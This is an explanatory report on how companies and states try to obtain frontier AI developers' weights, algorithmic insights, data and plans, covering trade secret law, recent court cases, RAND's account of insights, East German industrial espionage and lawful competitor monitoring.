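# Intelligence collection and trade secret theft in AI development: companies and states as targets

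## What counts as intelligence collection, trade secret theft and economic espionage

Intelligence collection in AI development is the effort by companies and governments to find out what their rivals have built, how they built it and what they will do next. The usual targets are frontier developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Much of the work is lawful, such as reading a rival's papers and job advertisements and trying out its products, but some of it is criminal. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a company conference room, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. He has pleaded not guilty.

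The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at US contractors that do classified work. In fiscal year 2025, it counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances. That was about 7% more than the year before, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*. The count is not limited to AI, so it doesn't show what share of the attempts involved AI.

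Lawyers and intelligence officers distinguish between activities that newspapers tend to lump together as industrial espionage. These distinctions determine whether someone has done ordinary work or faces prison.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build a model from three inputs: compute (specialised chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them), data, and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Training turns the inputs into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. A rival can buy or smuggle chips, but cannot duplicate a warehouse full of them. Data and weights are files, so a thief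 can copy them and leave the originals in place, and the owner may notice nothing. Insights are the hardest to guard because they are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are short enough to reveal in conversation at a party.

### Four activities and three questions

Intelligence collection, competitive monitoring, trade secret theft and economic espionage differ in who collects, from whom, by what means and for whose benefit. Intelligence collection is the broadest term and covers any collector, target or means. Competitive monitoring is one firm collecting information about another by lawful means. Anyone can commit trade secret theft, but the target must own a secret that the law recognises and the means must be improper. Economic espionage is trade secret theft intended to benefit a foreign state.

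**Intelligence collection** is the gathering of information about a rival for a decision-maker, by open or secret means. Some writers define intelligence more narrowly. In *Wanted*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Warner (2002) reviewed definitions in statutes, commission reports and memoirs and found that most of them equated intelligence with information. He objected that this would make atlases intelligence documents and journalists intelligence officers, and proposed "secret, state activity to understand or influence foreign entities" instead. Macpherson and Hastedt (2023), in *What is Intelligence?*, also included secrecy and the state in their definition. National Intelligence University's *Why Define Intelligence* (2024) still found overlapping and even contradictory meanings in use.

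Intelligence agencies use a broader definition. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists publicly available information as one of six basic sources, alongside intercepted signals and imagery, and attributes most collection from human sources to people who work openly, such as military attachés. This is closer to Warner's view than it looks, because he requires the collector's involvement to be secret, but the material itself can be public. For example, a foreign laboratory's job advertisements are public, but the laboratory might well reword the advertisements if it knew an analyst was studying them and for whom. Warner's definition still excludes companies as collectors, which makes it awkward to apply to AI, where companies are among the most interested parties.

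**Competitive monitoring** means following a rival firm through lawful sources such as its products, papers, job advertisements and buildings. Practitioners call it competitive intelligence and borrowed its methods from government. McGonagle's *Competitive Intelligence* (2016) recounts that Motorola set up one of the first full-time units after hiring Jan Herring, a career CIA officer, in 1983. The working cycle is much the same as in a state intelligence service (decide what to find out, gather, analyse, hand the result to someone who will use it), but the means differ. McGonagle excludes espionage from the field because it is a crime, and the professional society's definition, reproduced in Reference for Business' *Competitive Intelligence (CI)*, requires the work to be ethical as well as legal. The society's code requires practitioners to disclose who they are and whom they work for before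 interviewing anyone.

Collecting intelligence unethically can harm a firm even when the collection is legal. McGonagle described how the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble commissioned research on its competitor Unilever, and how the work passed through layers of subcontractors until Unilever accused one of them of trying to get hold of its rubbish. He saw no indication that the research firm had broken the law, but Procter & Gamble paid a settlement that observers put at 10 million dollars or more and agreed to stay out of a market niche for some years.

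**Trade secret theft** covers taking or copying a trade secret without authorisation, or receiving one knowing it was stolen. In the United States, the owner can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

**Economic espionage** is, in US law, stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls. The statute, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, forbids almost the same acts here as it does for ordinary trade secret theft, but the foreign beneficiary raises the maximum prison term from ten years to fifteen. A "foreign instrumentality" can be any firm or association that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates,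 so a theft for a state-backed laboratory can be economic espionage even if no intelligence officer took part. The same chapter exempts any otherwise lawful activity of a US government entity, so it puts no new limit on what American agencies may collect from companies abroad.

The Alfozan case shows why these distinctions matter. FBI director Kash Patel announced the arrest in the language of counterintelligence, the work of detecting, blocking or misleading other people's spies. The defence lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan only under a federal recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Investigators reportedly found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including some recordings of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government, according to Key4biz. On the public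 record, this is a case of alleged secret recording inside an AI company, and it would be premature to call it economic espionage.

### When information is a trade secret

Congress set out the test in section 1839 of Title 18, the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for this area of law. Taken apart, it has four conditions:

1. The information is financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information. Plans, designs, methods, processes and code all qualify, whether tangible or intangible and however the owner stores them.
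2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because others do not generally know it.
4. Others who could profit from it cannot readily find it out by proper means.

The first condition is easy to meet, and model weights, training code and the plan for next year's data centre all seem to meet it. Most of the difficulty is in meeting the other conditions.

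Whether a company's secrecy measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites cases in which judges looked for confidentiality agreements, restricted access and warnings to staff. In a case about machines at the tyre maker Goodyear, a fence, a security checkpoint and a ban on visitors' photographs were enough for a reasonable jury to find that the company had met the requirement. The appeals court added that a company need not hide machines from its own employees and suppliers who need them for their work. AI developers depend on that point, because a training method is of little use unless many engineers know it. The method remains a trade secret when it is shared with them under a duty of confidence, but not once it is published in a paper.

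The third and fourth conditions depend on who the "others" are. Until 2016 the statute referred to "the public", which, read literally, could have protected a technique that every competitor knew but laypeople did not. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who can obtain economic value from the information, matching the model law on which many states rely. For an AI technique, the "others" are therefore other developers and anyone else able to exploit it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, begins by requiring that the information be "actually secret".

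A trade secret gives its owner a claim only against misappropriation, which usually means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret through improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering (working out how a thing functions by examining it), independent derivation and any other lawful way of acquiring the information. Two laboratories that independently discover the same training technique may both use it, and each may continue to treat it as secret.

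OpenAI's staff training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child regularly turns up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. The questions alone are small talk, but the stranger commits misrepresentation by lying about who they are to get a protected answer, and inducement by persuading the employee to break a confidentiality agreement.

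Inducement was also the obstacle for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained xAI's secrets through its former employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and allowed xAI to try again. On June 15 she dismissed the amended version because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misappropriate anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reported that xAI cannot refile. Hiring someone whom a previous employer accuses of theft does not by itself make the new employer liable for theft.

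### Companies and states as collectors and as targets

Since collector and target can each be a firm or a state, there are four combinations.

| | Target: a firm | Target: a state |
|---|---|---|
| **Collector: a firm** | xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former employees; a judge dismissed the suit | A consultant offered inside information from the Pentagon to US defence contractors |
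| **Collector: a state** | A Google employee with ties to China took more than 2,000 confidential files on the company's data centre network | Soviet agents passed on designs from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme |

The category of states collecting from firms includes more than the work of trained spies. Under US law, a theft belongs in it if the thief intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit, even if no intelligence service asked for the material.

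Firms rarely spy on states. The Pentagon example comes from Operation Ill Wind, a 1980s FBI investigation into bribery and the sale of information among defence contractors and officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wire Taps, Big Waste, Wild Trips*, the first tip came from a former Navy employee who had joined a contractor and reported the consultant's offer. Such information was useful to contractors because the Pentagon was their customer. An AI developer that broke into a foreign government's programme would face a better-guarded target and risk prosecution for espionage, with no diplomatic protection for its people. Public cases of developers trying this are hard to find. Comparing companies and states as targets therefore means looking almost entirely at what states do, because only states regularly target both.

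### Acquiring a capability and estimating one

A collector may want to obtain what a rival has, or only to learn how far the rival has got. Laws and definitions tend to be written with one of these purposes in mind. Trade secret law deals mainly with people who take something valuable and use it. National security law deals more with learning about a rival. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) for that field defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, and the phrase does not require the collector to obtain the capability itself. Omand's *The enduring value of secret intelligence* similarly describes the secrets worth stealing as those about hostile intentions and the capacity to cause damage.

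Acquiring requires more than estimating. The collector needs either the weights or an insight plus the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an actor without these resources may find a stolen training recipe hard to exploit. An estimate can be based on fragments, such as a chip order, a run of new hires or a building's power supply, none of which would help anyone train a model.

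The spending figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek show how estimation works and how it can go wrong. DeepSeek reported 5.6 million dollars in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars. Both figures may be right, because they measure different things, but anyone who took the smaller one as the cost of the whole programme would have badly underestimated what it takes to compete.

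A thief soon finds out whether stolen weights run, but a wrong estimate of a rival's programme may look sound until the rival releases something unexpected. A rival who knows that others are watching can also feed them false signs. Estimates become outdated with every new training run, so the collector needs a continuing source, whereas one successful copy is enough to obtain a model. A programme can therefore be well protected against theft and still be easy to assess from outside. For example, a developer whose weights never leave a guarded building may reveal the scale of its next model through the electricity it buys.

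## What firms and states want to learn, and what they can use

Rival firms and foreign governments want many of the same things from a frontier developer but use them differently. A firm mostly wants to sell a better product, sooner or at a lower cost. A state may want to help its own companies do the same. It may also want warning of what a rival will soon be able to do, influence over the people in charge, or a way to disrupt a programme it fears.

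### The objects of collection

Model weights come closest to a finished product. A firm that obtained a rival's weights could run the model at once and adapt it with further training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model. Selling the model openly would be risky, because the owner might recognise it from its answers and sue. A state can avoid that risk by keeping the copy to itself. It could use the model for intelligence analysis or weapons research, and look for weaknesses in a system on which the rival country's agencies and companies rely.

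Algorithmic insights let a firm train its own models more cheaply. Their use is also harder to detect than the use of stolen weights, since outsiders often cannot tell which techniques went into a product. A government can pass these insights to a favoured developer, which may then manage with fewer or worse chips.

Designs for chips and data centres help a firm build larger clusters that break down less often and use less power. A Google employee with ties to China took files of this kind. Export controls make such designs more valuable to a state, because it cannot simply buy the equipment. According to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), East Germany came to rely more on industrial espionage as the Western trade embargo tightened. A hostile state could also use a data centre's plans to identify which power lines, cooling systems or spare parts the site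 cannot do without.

Training data may be worth more to a thief than the design of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some design changes improve efficiency only in very large training runs, so the split may be different at the frontier. A firm with a rival's data would save the cost of collecting and cleaning its own. A state could give the data to its developers, and if the data included users' conversations, the state would also learn something about the users.

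Product plans, such as launch dates and prices, are mainly useful to competitors, who can release their own products earlier or undercut the planned price. The plans lose most of their value on launch day. States have less use for them unless they reveal something like a planned sale to a foreign army.

Firms and states want to know about a developer's unannounced progress because its best internal model may be months ahead of anything outsiders can try. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. A competitor that had known in February how good the model was could have changed its plans, and a government could have begun to prepare for what the model could do.

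Developers also typically guard internal performance figures, such as pretraining loss, as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training; lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026 to help the industry agree on safety limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The figures showed that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A rival that had learned this in 2025 might have concluded that it could overtake OpenAI by improving its own pretraining.

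Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. Anthropic had been more guarded with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 and could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could advance other developers, according to a German repost of the METR report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

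Leaders' intentions are harder to collect because they may exist only in a few people's heads, and those people can change their minds. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. A competitor with a source inside could have checked the dates and decided whether it had six weeks to catch up. A state would want the same warning, and might also want to know who in the company favours slowing down and what pressure would sway them. Governments have long found each other's intentions among the hardest things to judge.

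### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

Insights vary the most of all these objects, from a single sentence to a system that took a large team a year to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three categories by the stage of a model's life at which they apply.

Pretraining and training-time insights include the model's architecture, the training algorithm, methods of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size. These insights have produced large and lasting gains, but a research team usually has to share them widely to use them.

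Post-training insights improve a base model after pretraining, the expensive part of training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A competitor who had stolen only the pretraining recipe would have missed that improvement.

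Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. They include software that lets a model use tools and ways to store its weights in less memory. Like post-training insights, they often cost little to apply, so a small team without a frontier developer's budget could steal them and use them to improve a model that anyone can download.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe each insight by six properties. The first four in the table affect how easily an insight leaks, and the last two affect how much an adversary would want it.

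| Property | What it describes | What it means for a collector |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How complex the insight is | One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Every extra person is another possible source |
| Medium | Where it exists: code, documents, slides, memory | The collector may need a file, or only a conversation |
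| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Competitors soon noticed the idea of reasoning models, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, chips and tasks | A technique that works everywhere is worth more than one tied to the owner's systems |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Some insights give an advantage for weeks, others for years |

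The same insight can be easier or harder to steal depending on its form, and a collector needs only one form of it. An insight's value doesn't indicate how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is among the most important ideas in the field and also among the easiest to pass on.

Stolen weights give the thief one model that can be used immediately, while a stolen insight may improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. Someone who had stolen it before its inventors published it would have had no new model, but could have made all their later models much more useful. For this reason, the RAND researchers consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. They do not quantify the loss from a particular theft.

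### A worked example: six months of progress

Past algorithmic progress gives a rough estimate of what a stolen insight is worth. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If an insight is worth *m* months of this progress and the halving time is *h* months, stealing it has the same effect as multiplying the thief's compute by 2^(*m*/*h*). For six months of progress, the multiplier is 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. A $100 million training run would then produce a result that would otherwise have cost about $170 million.

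The answer changes little with the choice of estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month figure with two others that imply halving times of six and seven and a half months, which would give multipliers of 2.0 and 1.7 respectively.

A thief six months behind the leader could not catch up by stealing algorithmic insights alone. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, or about 2.2 times in six months. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 1.7, so the leader's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) grows about 3.8 times. The stolen insights would provide the 1.7, but the thief would still need enough chips to increase physical compute about 2.2 times.

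The calculation also assumes that an insight is worth the same to everyone, which is often untrue. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs but help more as compute grows. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much compute 4 times as efficient. A thief with little compute could therefore gain little from stealing the leader's best idea.

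### Faster progress and the life of a secret

AI progress seems to have sped up since 2023, which affects what a secret is worth and how long it lasts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis from November, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

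Putting that seven into the formula would be a mistake, because loss also falls when a developer buys more chips, and the figures come from a single test set made from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was convinced that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, as stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reported, and thought that AI itself might account for 80% of it, though it called that number uncertain. If METR is right, most of the extra speed comes from techniques, data and the models that help to find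 them, which people can take out of the company on a disk or in their heads.

Suppose the halving time has dropped from eight months to four. Six months of progress would now multiply a thief's compute by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so a thief would gain more than before by stealing from a leader six months ahead. But any particular insight would lose its value sooner, because one worth a factor of 1.7 would now represent three months of research instead of six.

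How quickly a technique loses its value to a thief depends on which developers have sped up their research. If rivals would normally need six months to find the technique themselves, and every developer now works twice as fast, they will find it in three months and have less reason to steal it. If only the leader has sped up, because its best models do research that its rivals' models cannot, the rivals will still need six months. The technique may then be out of date at the leader but still new everywhere else, so it would make sense for the leader to protect methods its own researchers no longer use.

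OpenAI's curve may even be evidence that such secrets stay useful for a long time. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information largely explains the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research all at once in a model known as Spud. OpenAI similarly credits the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If some of those techniques existed in 2024, a spy could have obtained them well before they visibly improved OpenAI's models. A rival whose own pretraining was working well might even have used them before OpenAI did.

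### From stolen information to a working capability

Two obstacles that the calculation has so far left out can keep stolen information from becoming capability. The first is that some of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer who has watched many training runs fail may recognise the early signs of trouble without being able to state a rule. The second is a lack of absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge. A group usually builds that ability by doing similar research itself, so theft does not usually remove the need for research.

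American industrial spies in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries looked for machines and for skilled workers to run and maintain them, according to a history that Glitz and Meyersson quote. An AI company that hires a competitor's engineer likewise gains tacit knowledge, which helps explain why firms fight over departing staff as well as over files.

A written recipe can save a great deal of work even without the people who developed it. METR studied a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Across 82 recorded improvements, the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Someone who copies the finished recipe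 avoids those failures but also learns less about what to try next.

### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The best measurement of what a state gains from stealing technology comes from the Cold War. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a network of informants in West German companies, many of them mid-ranking engineers rather than heads of departments. A database of what they delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, each with its date of receipt, the source's code name and keywords on the content.

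Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in both countries. They tested whether the productivity gap between West and East narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information. They controlled for each side's own research and for how far behind the East German industry was at the start.

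A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran one test using only informants who were already active at the beginning of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited in response to later events, and another using cases where an informant suddenly stopped delivering. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The researchers also found that East German spying had no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, where it should have made no difference.

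Industrial espionage worked for East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) that without it, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate grew several times over between the 2017 working paper and the published version. The working paper put the average productivity gap between West and East Germany in 1989 at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, which is roughly equivalent to a fall in relative productivity of only 2 or 3%. Electronics depended on espionage far more than the average industry. The working paper put the gap there at 416% and estimated that it would have been 562% without espionage.

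Two findings are more relevant to AI than the average effect. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the volume of stolen files is a poor measure of the damage. The effect was also larger in industries that were already close to the West German technological frontier, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters.

East Germany's espionage tended to crowd out its own research and development. The historian Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because the secrecy around stolen technology clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson confirmed the harm to domestic research but considered the programme a success overall. Both views are consistent with East Germany's economy falling far behind, but less far than it would have without espionage.

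The study covers one dictatorship under embargo that spied on a neighbour with the same language, and its data end in 1989. Even so, a 2018 report relied heavily on the working paper to conclude that the European Union loses up to 60 billion euros in growth and 289,000 jobs to cybertheft, according to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*. The same paper converts the original finding into about 0.3% of extra income a year for East Germany, which is noticeable but too small to bring a country quickly to the technological frontier.

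### Are complex technologies harder to copy?

Theft may help imitators less than it used to. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Today China struggles to build fighters that match American ones, although it has had access to far more information about them than Germany had about the *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli dispute a common assumption in international relations, the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that latecomers catch up quickly because they can use the leaders' research for free.

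Complex systems are hard to copy from blueprints because small faults accumulate. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give the example of software with 5.9 defects in every thousand lines. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines. At that rate, it would have thousands of defects in each million, and a single one may be enough to make the aircraft unreliable. Blueprints do not show where faults will appear in an imitator's version. The imitator has to find them by testing, as the original maker did, and needs the same kind of experienced engineers and facilities.

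Others are more worried. Former National Security Agency director Keith Alexander feared that cyberespionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", a view Gilli and Gilli disputed in The Washington Post. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article. A writer in China-US Focus argued that by imitating American technology, China can spend less and produce equipment faster and in larger numbers than the United States, and may eventually overtake it. The same writer called backwardness an opportunity that a follower can fail to use, rather than an automatic advantage.

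Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Gilli and Gilli ask whether a thief can match the best weapon in the world. A government that wants to narrow the gap, or to have many adequate aircraft instead of a few excellent ones, may be satisfied with much less. Glitz and Meyersson's results suggest that a state can gain from theft for twenty years without ever catching up.

### A weight file can simply be run

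Complexity protects AI models from copying less than it protects engines, because the weight file already contains the results of training. A thief who has the file doesn't need to manufacture parts or work out why a copy overheats, as someone copying an engine might. A copy of the weights is identical to the original and performs as well on suitable hardware. To use it, the thief needs little of the extensive tacit knowledge that the owner's engineers needed to train the model.

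The thief still needs chips to run the model, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of them. The deployment insights in RAND's third category are therefore useful alongside stolen weights, because they determine how much work a given number of chips can do. When the owner releases a better model, the thief is left with an old one and only a partial idea of how to build the next.

Stolen methods are generally harder to use than stolen weights. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, written for another company's chips and data, may fail in many small ways when it is moved. A chip design is even harder to use, because the thief needs a factory that can make the chip. Short insights are easier to use. An engineer who already trains large models may need only a sentence to know what to try, and can run an experiment to see whether it works.

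The East German finding about closeness to the frontier probably applies to AI too. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget, partly because of algorithmic innovations. Engineers who can do that could make good use of a rival's recipe, whereas a government starting from nothing could not and would gain more from a weight file.

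AI may also make it easier to absorb stolen knowledge. A capable model can explain unfamiliar code and help adapt it to different hardware, so a thief who has the weights also has some of the expertise needed to exploit other stolen material. That blurs RAND's distinction between stealing a model to use and stealing the means to build the next one. According to stol.it, METR's researchers cautioned that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important phases of training. A state that wants to build its own frontier models from stolen secrets therefore still needs engineers.

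## How companies lawfully monitor their competitors

A developer can learn a lot about its rivals without stealing anything. It can test what they have released, work out how they built it, and look for signs of what they are preparing. Signs of future models are the most valuable but also the easiest to misread.

### Following a rival step by step

On the day a company releases a model, its competitors can buy access like any other customer and run their own tests. They learn what the model does well, where it fails and how it uses tools. This information comes late, because the company has usually finished pretraining the model months before. Public benchmark scores are less reliable than private tests, since a developer can tune its model to a well-known benchmark, and the questions may be in the training data.

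Prices and speed give some idea of what a model costs to run. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers, measures both as a customer would experience them. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore includes a cost per task alongside the list price. The speed figures are averages over the past five days, according to the company's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, so they are almost current. Outsiders can't tell from the price whether a fast, cheap model is small, runs more efficiently, or is being sold at a loss.

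Papers and system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, usually appear with the model or later, and sometimes describe methods. If a developer also states the model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate the training compute. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, gives the usual formula, which is six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens processed. When developers leave these figures out, analysts often extend past trends, which can produce wrong estimates. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described how OpenAI broke the trend.

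Patents are slower still, because the US patent office generally publishes an application 18 months after filing, by which time an AI technique may be obsolete. Companies also patent ideas they never use and keep some of their best ones secret. Job advertisements can give months of warning, because a company has to recruit before it can start a project. But a company may advertise for a project it later drops, or leave an advertisement up after filling the post.

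Building and pollution permits can give the longest warning. Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, applied for an air permit for gas turbines in January 2025, according to Cleanview, which tracks data centres and power projects. The first phase opened eight months later. But permits describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had intended to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts (GW) but moved that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft arranged with Crusoe to use the adjacent site. A rival relying on the old plan would have wrongly attributed Microsoft's computing capacity to OpenAI.

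Suppliers' financial accounts show how much hardware they are shipping. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate, published about a month after the quarter ended, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. The total doesn't show who will use the chips, and Google sells many TPUs to Anthropic, its competitor.

Developers that sell shares to the public have to disclose more. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, revealed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures that end in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.ai, so the data were between three and seven months old when published. Z.ai's figure also left out spending on hardware it owned.

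Press leaks and industry gossip are often the quickest sources and the hardest to check. A leak may come from someone with a grievance or something to sell. A rival's staff may also repeat a rumour until it looks like several independent reports.

### How outsiders misjudged Google in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google replaced the leadership of its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Two days later the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the laboratory's chances of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero". Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, cited the departure of well-known researchers, slower growth in use of Google's models and industry rumours that the next model would be weak. Many outsiders had similar doubts. In early September Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and its flagship model was months overdue, according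 to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index with a score of 59, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

SemiAnalysis had most of its facts right. Researchers had left, and Google's models had fallen behind. But these facts reflected the previous year's work and were weak evidence about the model Google was then training. Lundy notes in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Google had mentioned that model on its July earnings call, but announcing that a model is in pretraining doesn't show how good it will be.

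Artificial Analysis changed the tests behind its ranking the day before Carbon's result, and Chinese open models lost tens of percent of their scores overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. A competitor watching only the ranking might have thought that the Chinese developers had fallen behind. The new tests probably don't explain all of Google's recovery, since Carbon also did well on Arena.ai's separate comparison of performance and cost.

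### From a photograph to a training run

Epoch AI publishes estimates of data centres, chips and training runs that a company would once have needed its own analysts to produce. It estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies for business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

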